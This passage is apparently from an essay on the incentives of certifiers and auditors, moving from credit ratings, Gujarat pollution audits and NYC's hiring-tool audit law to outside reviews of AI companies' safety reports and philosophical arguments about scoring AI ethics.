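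Lizzeri's general result is that, in a class of such markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, but this depends on quality being fixed. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013), a later paper on certifiers that can be bribed, points out that when producers choose their quality, a certifier has to reveal information to give them a reason to invest in it. The later paper is the better guide for hiring tools, which vendors can improve. Lizzeri's model still explains how a certificate with a very low bar can be profitable without any corruption.

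Lizzeri shows that competition between certifiers can remove the problem in this model by leading to full disclosure. A second certifier could offer to prove that the best tool is worth 90, and the tool's vendor would have good reason to switch.

### Shopping for a rating

Credit rating agencies assess how likely a bond or other investment is to default, and the issuer usually pays for the rating. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) reach a much less favourable conclusion about competition between agencies. In their model, agencies make no binding promise to report truthfully, and some investors take every rating at face value.

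In the model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one never defaults and a bad one defaults with probability p. The agency posts a fee f and then receives private evidence, correct with probability e, about the investment. The agency shows the issuer a proposed rating, and the issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. Since no issuer pays for a bad rating, the agency earns its fee only by giving a good one.

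If the agency gives a good rating against its own evidence and the investment defaults, investors find out and stop believing it. The agency then loses future profits worth R. When its evidence is bad, the chance that this happens is e × p, so the agency inflates the rating if

f > e × p × R

With e = 0.8, p = 0.5 and R = 20, the expected loss is 8, so an agency that charges 10 will inflate the rating. If R were 30, the expected loss would be 12 and the agency would rate honestly. When more investors trust ratings blindly, an inflated rating is worth more to the issuer, which will pay a higher fee for it. Bolton and colleagues therefore expect more inflation in boom years, when investors are less careful and fewer defaults expose the agencies.

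Suppose there are two agencies and both are honest. A bad investment has a 20% chance of a good rating from one agency, but a 36% chance of at least one good rating from the two (1 − 0.8²). If one rating is good and the other bad, publishing both would cancel them out, but the issuer can publish the good one and withhold the other. Trusting investors, unlike careful ones, don't notice that a rating is missing. The same arithmetic applies to an unsound vendor that tries a second audit after failing the first.

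Bolton and colleagues find that, over a broad range of assumptions, the market works less well with two rating agencies than with one. They also cite a study of corporate bonds in which the quality of ratings declined as a third agency, Fitch, became a stronger competitor. That fits their model, although other things may have changed in the same years.

Whether competition among AI certifiers would help depends largely on the buyers. It can bring out more information if councils ask why a vendor shows only one certificate, but if they only look for a logo, it gives vendors more chances to obtain one.

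Bolton and colleagues examine several remedies for inflated ratings. If the issuer pays before it knows the result, the agency gains nothing by inflating the rating, but the issuer can still hide a bad one. Requiring every rating to be published would stop that. An agency that is paid whatever rating it gives may then do careless work, so somebody also has to check its methods.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

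The Indian state of Gujarat requires highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who measures air and water pollution on three visits. Under the rules, the regulator recertified auditors every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its licence. Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all told researchers that the audits were unreliable.

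In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement with the state regulator over two years. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit these audits and randomly assigned about half to the new system.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
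| Who pays | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Who checks the readings | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which measured a random 20% again without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on how closely readings matched the checks |

A full audit of a typical textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. Auditors usually charged less than that, which means many were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

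The researchers also had the colleges check some plants under the usual system to find out how false the ordinary reports were. About 29% of the auditors' readings at these plants falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors reported 73% of plants just below that limit, where a report attracts little attention, while the colleges found only 19% there.

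The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so better auditors can't explain the result. But the new system didn't end false reporting. Auditors still placed 39% of its plants just below the limit for particles, compared with 14% in the colleges' checks.

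About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because they released less water pollution. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance, as was the rise of 2.7 percentage points in the share of readings within the legal limits. The improvement came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punishes most severely. The average effect is sensitive to a few extreme readings in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think that those readings were genuine.

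The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants got all four together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. The changes also depend on one another. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor whom nobody checks, and a randomly assigned auditor can't measure pollution if the fee doesn't cover the lab tests.

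A city that wanted to copy this for hiring tools could collect a levy from vendors, assign auditors from a list and have a second team repeat a fifth of the audits. The second team could recalculate the results from the same applicant records and catch invented or selective figures. It could not settle which definition of fairness is right, whereas the colleges in Gujarat had a legal limit and standard instruments. Gujarat's regulator had also cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. Without penalties, an accurate audit would give a vendor much less reason to change its product.

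### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. Hundreds of thousands of women received PIP implants before the French authorities stopped sales in 2010. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland, PIP's notified body, had approved the company's quality system, which was required to sell the implants in Europe with a CE mark.

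TÜV Rheinland visited the breast implant manufacturer PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit beforehand. It did not test the implants or inspect PIP's business records, which could have shown what silicone the company was buying. PIP was able to deceive its certifier partly because it knew when the auditors were coming and what they would look at.

The courts disagreed about whether the certifier was to blame. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), a case brought by a German patient, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left national law to decide when patients could claim damages. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then dismissed the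 patient's claim, but in 2021 a French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

The threat of a lawsuit is a weak substitute for checking certifiers while they work, because a lawsuit comes after the harm and its outcome depends on what the rules required at the time. The EU has since changed those rules for medical devices, and notified bodies must now visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years.

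### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has allowed employers to use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion only if an auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to November 2024.

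The auditor compares how often a tool selects applicants of each sex and racial group. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so a tool with a ratio of 0.5 satisfies the law as long as the employer publishes the figure. This makes the audit closer to a compulsory disclosure than to a certificate. The law also doesn't require the audit to cover age or disability.

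Gerchick and colleagues searched for hundreds of hours and found 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of the 500 largest US companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of such companies used software to track applicants. The city kept no public register that they knew of, and some employers or auditors had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

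The law doesn't cover all tracking software, and employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers theirs, so the gap between 2% and 98% doesn't measure how many employers broke the law. A missing audit can mean that the tool is exempt, that the employer has interpreted the law in its own favor, or that it has ignored the law. The earlier study *Null Compliance* (2024) is named after this uncertainty.

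Employers also have a reason to publish selectively. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a search of 267 employers that found only 14 audit reports, most of which showed results that met the four-fifths rule. The researchers suspected that employers were withholding unfavourable audits. An audit that shows discrimination could help a rejected applicant sue, so a company's lawyers might consider it safer to break the city's law than to publish. Such withheld audits correspond to the unpublished ratings in Bolton and colleagues' model. A legal duty to publish has not eliminated them because the city cannot easily see which audits are missing.

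Missing data can also make a published result look better than it is. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, which is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex, and the tool selected 10 of them. If all 50 were women, the true rate for women would be 55 out of 150, or about 37%, and the ratio would fall to 0.73. Gerchick and colleagues found that many audited tools could be in violation of the four-fifths rule once they allowed for applicants with missing data. This means the audits can't rule out a violation, but it doesn't show that the tools discriminated.

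The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, published an audit of its enforcement. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews and poor handling of complaints. The comptroller's own summary, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, adds that the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit.

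STMicro's *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an IT company's blog post, gives figures from the comptroller's report. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints. The comptroller's staff also made 12 test calls to the city about the law, and only three reached the right place. Relying on complaints was unlikely to work because applicants who don't know that software screened them can't complain about it.

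New York thus made audits compulsory but left most of the usual incentives in place, because employers and vendors still commission the auditors and the city does not routinely redo any of their work. If the council buys the hiring tool, it could write stricter terms into the contract. It could choose the auditor itself, require the vendor to hand over every audit of the tool, including abandoned ones, and ask how many applicants each audit left out.

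### Outside testers of advanced AI models

Developers of the most advanced models also invite outsiders to test the models, often before release. The developer usually decides whom to invite, how long the testers have and how much of the system they can see. Even unpaid testers depend on the developer for access to the next model, and may hesitate to publish a result that could end that access.

For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to describe their relationship with each outside evaluator, including financial and governance ties and whether the evaluator depended on the company commercially. This is more informative than counting external tests, because a company can commission many tests from a firm that could not survive without its business. But the answers are self-reported and cover only the companies that returned the survey.

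The institute's reviewers credited Anthropic with a commitment to third-party audits and OpenAI with strong external testing. They also found that leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. Proposals to slow development have the same weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of a coordinated pause under verifiable terms, but according to the institute, the proposals don't specify who would judge whether the conditions for starting or ending a pause had been met.

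### Raters that the companies don't pay

The companies in the AI Safety Index do not pay the Future of Life Institute for their grades, so it can't lose customers by failing them, a risk that may tempt a paid certifier to grade too kindly. But the institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and bad grades for the industry support its argument that companies can't be left to regulate themselves. A rater in this position may be tempted to grade too harshly.

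Two of the index's 37 indicators show the overlap between rating and campaigning. One records whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the institute organised, and the other records whether the company answered the institute's survey.

There is a reasonable case both for scoring companies on whether they support a conditional ban on superintelligence and for giving them a point for answering the survey. A company that says superintelligence could be catastrophic but won't support a conditional ban on building it reveals something about its priorities. The survey covers matters that companies rarely publish, such as internal whistleblowing rules, and the point gives them a reason to disclose. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that companies showed little or no interest in the survey at first, but more than half took part in 2026. He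 also said it was already affecting discussions inside the companies, though he is hardly a neutral witness.

The statement indicator is harder to justify than the survey. Both belong to the information-sharing domain, but a company can be very open and still oppose the ban. A company's endorsement would fit better in a separate record of policy positions that doesn't count toward the grade.

The survey indicator does reward disclosure, but only to one organisation. A company that published the same facts on its website would earn no credit for this indicator. A company may also lose credit on other indicators if it ignores the survey, because the answers serve as evidence for them.

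The effect on the totals is probably small. If the experts weighted all ten indicators in the domain equally, a company with full marks on both indicators would score about 0.14 points higher on the 4.3-point scale than if it had received none, which is less than Anthropic's 0.38-point lead over OpenAI. But Z.ai, which answered the survey, finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not, and the survey indicator alone could add 0.07. Because the experts choose their own weights, nobody outside the panel can tell whether the survey indicator determined which company came fifth.

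The institute has taken several steps to separate its campaigning from the grades. It leaves the grading to outside experts and publishes the evidence for each company together with the survey answers, so a company or a critic can point out mistakes. It also gives reviewers absolute standards for each grade, which should discourage them from grading companies against one another.

These safeguards protect the facts better than the judgements. The institute selects the experts and looks for people without conflicts of interest, but someone with no financial stake can still hold a firm view. Axios notes that several panel members, including Stuart Russell and David Krueger, share significant concerns about advanced AI. Another member, Sneha Revanur, leads an organisation that advocates regulation. People who study these risks closely may well be worried because of what they have learned, and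 a panel without them would lack expertise. Still, a low grade would be harder to dismiss if someone else chose the panel or if it included a few qualified sceptics.

A severe panel would lower every company's grade but not necessarily change the ranking. The index's ranking of Anthropic above xAI is therefore more persuasive than its conclusion that no company deserves better than a C+. SaferAI's similar ranking partly supports this order, though the two assessments share some evidence.

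Confidentiality may let reviewers give a powerful company low grades without fear of reprisal. The institute could still publish their individual grades without names, along with company totals that leave out the two disputed indicators. Readers could then see how much the experts disagreed and whether the institute's own campaign had affected any company's rank.

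## How an assessment without a score is carried out

Assessors who give no score still have to choose a panel, decide how far to trust the organisation they are assessing, and turn many observations into practical advice. Z-Inspection, which Brusseau's team used on the heart-diagnosis device, has a published procedure for this. It began when computer scientists tried to apply the EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI to a real system. They could assess its technical properties but not its medical or ethical implications, so they brought in people who could. Vetter, Amann and colleagues (2023) describe the process in *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice*, written after five assessments, four of them in healthcare.

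### Assembling the team

The assessors first meet the system's owner, the organisation responsible for developing or using it. Together they establish who asked for the assessment, what will happen to the results, what must stay confidential and whether the assessment will leave out anyone important. They also agree on its scope, which includes the people and institutions around the software. The assessors then check for conflicts of interest. If the owner bought the system from a vendor, the vendor does not join the assessment team, and in some cases the assessors have communicated with the vendor only through the owner.

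Vetter and colleagues recommend a team of 10 to 20. Their example has 15 members: a leader, a note-taker, two representatives of the owner, three experts in the field where the system is used, three technical experts, two lawyers, two ethicists and a representative of the users. They also want someone to represent the people affected by the system, but the example doesn't assign a separate member to that role. A team like this assessing the hiring tool would include a recruiter but not necessarily a job applicant.

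### A system that listens for cardiac arrest

*On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau et al., 2021) assesses a system that analyses calls to Copenhagen's emergency number. Dispatchers had failed to recognise about a quarter of cardiac arrests outside hospital. Each dispatcher hears only 10 to 20 cardiac arrest calls a year, and a patient's chance of survival falls by roughly 10% for every minute without resuscitation. The emergency service therefore had a start-up build a model that transcribes the call and looks for patterns in the questions and answers. If these suggest a cardiac arrest, the model alerts the dispatcher, who may ignore the alert.

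The assessors began with scenarios of use, which describe who is involved, what each person wants and what happens at each stage. In a typical call, a woman reports that her husband has collapsed. The dispatcher asks whether he is conscious, and she says no and mentions that his lips are blue. The alert appears, and the dispatcher has to decide whether to tell her to start chest compressions. From such calls, the assessors saw that the result depends on the dispatcher's reaction as well as the model's accuracy.

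The next step is to match claims with evidence. The owner hoped the system would help dispatchers recognise cardiac arrests sooner and so save lives. For that to happen, the model has to recognise arrests early, dispatchers have to act on its alerts, and more patients have to survive as a result. The evidence for each of these is quite different.

In a study of 108,607 recorded calls, 918 of them about cardiac arrests, the model missed fewer arrests than the dispatchers and recognised them faster, with a median time of 44 seconds against 54. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) then reported a randomised trial with live calls. According to Zicari and colleagues, the model again recognised more arrests than unaided dispatchers, but dispatchers who saw its alerts did not do significantly better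 than those who didn't. Neither study measured survival, which the owner told the assessors would have taken about eight years in one city.

The assessors reproduced the trial's findings from anonymised data. They could not examine the model itself, because its details belonged to the vendor and the assessors had not signed a confidentiality agreement.

To explain why the alerts didn't help, Zicari and colleagues suggest that dispatchers may have distrusted the system, paid too little attention to the alerts or grown tired of false alarms, since fewer than one alert in five was correct. They also ask whether dispatchers should be free to ignore an alert. If the model recognises more cardiac arrests than dispatchers do, people may die when dispatchers ignore its alerts, but requiring dispatchers to follow them would reduce human control.

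The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many extra false alarms the model would raise for each extra cardiac arrest it caught. The estimate assumes that dispatchers recognise 75 of every 100 arrests and the model recognises 85. In the recorded calls, 33% of the dispatchers' suspicions were correct, compared with 20.9% of the model's. At those rates, dispatchers would raise about 152 false alarms and the model about 322. Following the model alone would catch ten more arrests but raise about 170 more false alarms, or 17 for each extra arrest. A false alarm can take an ambulance away from another patient, and chest compressions can break a healthy person's ribs, although a conscious person would probably resist. The assessors describe this conflict but do not estimate its size, which they could have done without giving the system a score.

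### From free descriptions to seven requirements

Up to this point, the experts describe problems in their own words. In the Copenhagen case they worked in four separate groups (ethics; law and healthcare; healthcare; and machine learning) so that no single view would influence everyone. Each group then linked its problems to the EU guidelines' four principles and seven requirements. Zicari and colleagues write that finding issues was easy but stopping was hard. Because the list of requirements was fixed, the groups had to reach a common result, and some nuance was lost. A joint workshop merged their work into ten issues, five of which are listed here, each with the closest recommendation.

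| What the assessors noticed | EU requirement | Closest recommendation to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| It is unclear whether dispatchers should defer to an alert | Human agency and oversight | None that settles the question |
| The model may work less well for callers with other languages or accents | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Use more representative training data, or warn dispatchers when the model is unreliable |
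| The alert comes without a reason | Transparency | Show what led to the alert |
| Dispatchers did not improve significantly | Societal and environmental wellbeing | Study how the dispatchers' questions affect the model's accuracy |
| It is unclear whether the tool is legally a medical device | Technical robustness and safety | Ask the authorities whether it needs certification |

The remaining recommendation was to involve future patients and callers in redesigning the system.

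The assessors also listed nine tensions between values and sorted them by how resolvable they were. They called a tension a true dilemma if any AI system for the same task would face it, a dilemma in practice if it came from this system's own features, and a false dilemma if a known technical procedure would remove it. They classified eight of the nine as true dilemmas.

One of the eight is doubtful. The assessors treat fairness against accuracy as a true dilemma because the model may be accurate on average but discriminate against minorities, which they trace to biased training data. Yet they also recommend more representative data, which they expect to make the model work better for dialect speakers and non-native speakers. That would make fairness against accuracy a dilemma in practice. The label matters because, as Vetter and colleagues explain, it usually changes the advice owners get.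 In a true dilemma they should be open about the trade-off they have chosen, while a dilemma in practice often calls for a technical fix, such as collecting more data.

The owner received ten issues, nine tensions and five preliminary recommendations, but no answer yet to the assessment's opening question of whether the system and its use were trustworthy. Zicari and colleagues left the formal checking of claims, the ranking of issues by urgency and the final results to a later paper. Until then, an owner with money for only one repair couldn't tell from the list whether to improve cybersecurity or find out why the alerts didn't help.

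Neither paper explains why Z-Inspection gives no score. Vetter and colleagues write that the initiative is not a certifying body and compare its role to scientific peer review. This explains why it issues no certificate, but not why it gives no score, since peer reviewers often give grades. The Copenhagen team also planned to use the EU's online self-assessment tool, which produces a score, as one aid in checking claims. Z-Inspection's practice is consistent with the philosophical case others have made against scoring, but doesn't appear to be based on it.

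### Common questions without a ranking

Z-Inspection examines one system at a time, while UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology examines how well prepared a whole country is to put ethical principles for AI into practice. It collects quantitative and qualitative indicators, but UNESCO states that its aim is not to rank countries. The figures can instead help explain a country's situation. If a third of the population has no internet access, for example, an online procedure for complaints about AI will miss many of the people it is meant to protect. However, UNESCO can't stop others from turning published figures into a league table.

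The OECD's reporting framework for the G7's code of conduct leaves even more for the reader to judge, because it provides only the companies' own answers. If a company answers that it tests its models for bias before release, a reader cannot evaluate that answer without knowing which tests it ran, which groups it compared and whether a bad result has ever delayed a release. Z-Inspection's assessors can ask the owner such questions in a workshop, but most readers of a published report cannot question the company.

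### Close reading of companies' safety claims

Developers of advanced models also publish reports on their own safety tests. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025), these reports build trust by giving evidence for safety claims and let outsiders examine the methods. Even without access to the model, a careful outsider can still assess whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

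In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) assessed the reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic without scoring them. He also runs AI Lab Watch, which gave Meta a score of 5%.

Stein-Perlman's example from OpenAI concerns biological weapons. The company said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, which would cross its threshold for high risk, and therefore claimed that o3 was still below the threshold. The evidence was four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI thought the test could measure little further improvement. On the other three, OpenAI's results matched or clearly exceeded those of human experts. Stein-Perlman objects that such results seem to suggest a dangerous ability, and that OpenAI neither explained why they didn't nor said what result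 would have changed its mind.

This doesn't prove that o3 was dangerous, since a model can answer exam questions better than an expert and still be of little help to a novice in a laboratory. But OpenAI would have needed to make that argument and support it with evidence, and a reader can't do that for the company.

Stein-Perlman also argues that companies often underestimate their models by testing them badly. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods, the result on one set rose from 5% to 100%. He adds that Meta's model did not have dangerous cyber capabilities. Meta's conclusion was correct, but its test couldn't support it, and a score for the accuracy of the conclusion would have hidden this.

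The post on the forum LessWrong has 13 comments, none of which is identified as a company's reply. Stein-Perlman writes there that he doubts test results have much influence on companies' decisions.

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and the review led to an exchange with the company. Anthropic had claimed there was a very low risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable one, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's argument claim by claim.

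Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero, so even 16 answers of "unlikely" couldn't establish that the risk was very low.

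Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and later reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR objects that the company questioned only those whose answers implied more risk, although METR found no sign of strong pressure. It also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR further objects that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating all of it.

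METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion, because of its own tests of the model and because months of public use had produced no credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a risky field of research. It would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone.

The review contains grades but no total score. METR rates the rigour of the argument for each of five main claims, and the adequacy of the information for two of them, in words such as "sufficient" or "significant issues". It states separately whether it agrees with each claim. A single score would hide cases where METR accepts a conclusion but finds the argument for it weak, and readers need to know both.

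Anthropic was expected to correct its account of the survey, and METR published a second version of the review that assumes the correction. Anthropic had the right to veto publication. It made no redactions, but METR wants the company to be able to redact future reviews, not veto them. The review took nine weeks from its official start to publication, and it doesn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had by then. Such reviews also depend on someone asking for them. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog thezvi, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 report but had not.

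### Where the method breaks

The choice of experts determines which problems an assessment can find. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their past teams lacked specialists in human behaviour and interface design. In Copenhagen this was a serious gap, because the main puzzle was why people didn't benefit from an alert on a screen. The team could list possible reasons but lacked the people best qualified to test them. Readers can at least see who took part, because the paper names everyone. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most reports on AI evaluations leave out the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

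Z-Inspection also needs the owner's goodwill. The owner asks for the assessment, supplies most of the facts and decides whether to follow the advice, and Vetter and colleagues noticed that owners tended to control the description of how their system would be used. The Copenhagen team excluded the vendor, but Blomberg and Christensen, who worked for the emergency service and had run the trial, co-wrote the paper. The paper is still critical of the system, which is mildly reassuring, but an organisation that volunteers for such an assessment is probably more open to criticism than one with something to hide.

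The assessors are volunteers and take no money from the owner, so they don't depend on fees as a certifier does, but relying on volunteers also limits what they can do. Vetter and colleagues report that volunteers contributed unevenly and that the team couldn't carry out code reviews, security reviews or simulated attacks because too few qualified people were available. The assessments still take a lot of work. In an assessment of a system that reads lung images of COVID-19 patients, more than 40 experts found over 50 issues, and the team had to build a language-processing tool to group them. If the council wanted teams of 15 to assess all eleven hiring products, it would have to fill 165 places.

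There is also little evidence that a second team would reach the same result. In the lung case, working groups assigned similar issues to very different EU requirements. Vetter and colleagues regard such differences as a strength, because each profession sees a different side of a problem. That is reasonable when a lawyer and a doctor notice different things, but less convincing when they file the same thing under different requirements, because an owner who counts the issues under each requirement will then get a false picture. In the Copenhagen list, for example, the finding that dispatchers did not improve significantly appears under accuracy in one issue and under societal wellbeing in another.

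A second team might also have caught some inconsistencies. Zicari and colleagues report that dispatchers helped design the alert in several workshops, but they also list as an issue that dispatchers were not involved in designing the system. Both statements could be true if the dispatchers worked only on the alert, but the discrepancy affects what the owner should do. Consulting dispatchers is an obvious remedy if they had no part in the design, but the owner needs a different one if they helped design the alert and still didn't benefit from it. The paper also suggests that an explanation might mention the caller's tone of voice or breathing sounds, although the current model uses only the words.

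Neither paper reports that two complete teams assessed the same system independently. An easier check is already possible because the working groups write their first reports separately. Z-Inspection could publish those reports before merging them, so that readers could count how many of the serious problems more than one group found.

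## The arguments for declining to score

Z-Inspection's papers don't argue against scores, but others do. An assessor can give at least five reasons for declining to score, besides the risk that a public score will distort conduct. Adding up grades, ranking, certifying and judging are separate acts, and few of these reasons justify refusing all four.

### No ground truth

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, conclude that nobody can build a benchmark for how ethical an AI system is. Their main argument, which a journal published in revised form in 2025, has three premises:

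1. A benchmark compares a system's answers with correct ones.
2. Ethical questions have correct answers only if there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, and people can find out what these facts are.
3. Philosophers disagree about whether such facts exist, so researchers can't take them for granted.

These premises support, at most, the conclusion that nobody is entitled to present a benchmark score as a measure of ethics until someone settles whether moral facts exist. They don't show that such a measure is impossible, because if moral facts exist, so do correct answers.

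The main example is the Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving cars that can't avoid an accident. Players choose whom the car should spare, such as its passengers or pedestrians. A developer could score a car's software by how often it makes the same choice as the average player. LaCroix and Luccioni object that this measures agreement with the players, and that what people say they want doesn't settle what a car ought to do. In addition, philosophers design such dilemmas to bring out conflicts between moral theories, so they have no right answer to score against.

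One objection is that a moral test can have correct answers even if there are no moral facts. Unicorns don't exist, yet a program can learn to tell pictures of unicorns from pictures of zebras, and we can mark its answers right or wrong. LaCroix and Luccioni reply that this works because people agree on what counts as a unicorn. A moral test that relied on agreement would measure social conventions, which vary from place to place, and its makers should say so.

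This reply does not rule out a different kind of score. LaCroix and Luccioni want researchers to ask how closely a system follows a stated set of values, and whose values they are. An assessor can often measure how closely a system follows them. If the council requires that women reach the shortlist at no less than 80% of the rate for men, and men at no less than 80% of the rate for women, a test of the hiring tool has a correct result whether or not moral facts exist. OpenAI's tests against its own Model Spec work this way, as do the decisional value scores of Waters and colleagues, who accept that people may never agree on what the underlying ethical concepts mean.

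LaCroix and Luccioni argue that talking about values doesn't imply a standard for benchmarking. They are right, but their argument doesn't rule out scoring a model against a standard that somebody has stated precisely. The score must be described accurately, so OpenAI can report that a model complied with the company's rules in 89% of test conversations, but not that the model is 89% ethical. The score also can't show whether the rules are good, or whether the right people chose them. With a hiring tool, for example, a recruiter may want a quick shortlist and the council a defensible procedure, while applicants, who had no say in choosing the tool, want someone to read their applications.

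Another argument in the paper doesn't depend on moral facts. A system in use can meet endlessly many situations, and no test covers them all. A chess program that mishandles an unfamiliar position loses a game at worst, but a hospital system that mishandles an unfamiliar case can kill a patient. This is a good reason to distrust high scores, but a score can still give an upper bound on how often a system fails. If the hiring tool makes no serious error in 3,000 cases drawn at random from the council's applications, the council can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.1% (3 divided by 3,000). With 5,000 similar applications a year, that still allows up to about five serious errors a year. Interpretive assessors can't cover every situation either, and they usually examine far fewer cases.

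The lack of ground truth is therefore a reason not to score, rank or certify systems as "ethical" in general, but it doesn't rule out grades, rankings or pass marks against a declared standard. If it did, it would also rule out a written judgement that the tool treats rejected applicants unfairly, because that judgement depends on contested values as much as a number does.

### Values without a common unit

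Someone who accepts separate grades for privacy and fairness may still deny that they can be added up. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, calls two values incommensurable if no common unit measures both, and two things incomparable if they can't be ranked. Things can sometimes be ranked even when the values involved are incommensurable. The council can be sure that a tool that publishes applicants' medical records is worse than one that gives clumsy explanations, even if it can't say by how many units.

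An average needs a common unit. Averaging the hiring tool's scores to get 74 assumes that one more point for fairness makes up for one point less for human control. If assessors know only which grades are higher than others, the result depends on how they turn grades into numbers. Suppose tool X has an A for privacy and a C for explanation, and tool Y has two Bs. If A, B and C count as 4, 3 and 1, Y averages 3 and X averages 2.5. If they count as 5, 3 and 2, X averages 3.5 and Y averages 3. Both conversions rank A above B and B above C.

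A defender of total scores can reply that an agreed unit is good enough. According to Chang, even Aristotle, who denied that money measures all values, hinted that a stipulated currency might be good enough in practice. The council could decide how much privacy it would give up for better explanations and use that rate to choose its own tool. This is a fair defence of a total for one buyer, but a public index serves many buyers, who may want different rates.

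### The small-improvement argument

Even a ranking without units may sometimes be impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recounts Joseph Raz's example of someone who must choose between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either. If they were, a slight improvement to the legal career would make it the better choice, and it doesn't seem to.

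The same reasoning applies to hiring tools. Tool A deletes applicants' data after 30 days but explains its decisions only briefly. Tool B explains every rejection in full but keeps the data for two years.

1. For the council's purposes, A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, which is the same as A but deletes data after 29 days, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

Suppose that neither A nor B is better than the other, and that A+ is better than A but not better than B. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. A+ is better than A but not B, so A and B aren't equally good either.

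A critic can reject the first premise by saying that one tool is better and the council doesn't know which. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002) replies with two examples. In the first, someone who has tasted a coffee and a tea can know that neither tastes better to her, because she is the authority on her own taste. This hardly helps the council, which has no such authority over what is good for applicants. In the second, a committee studies the writings of two philosophers in depth and concludes that neither shows more talent. The members have positive evidence for this conclusion, and a critic would have to explain why careful people so often make the same mistake. This example is closer to the council's case, but only if the council has studied both tools closely.

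*The small improvement argument* (2008) raises a different objection, that "better" may be vague in the way that "bald" is, so that it is neither true nor false that A is better than B. Chang grants that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness, and argues against that explanation separately.

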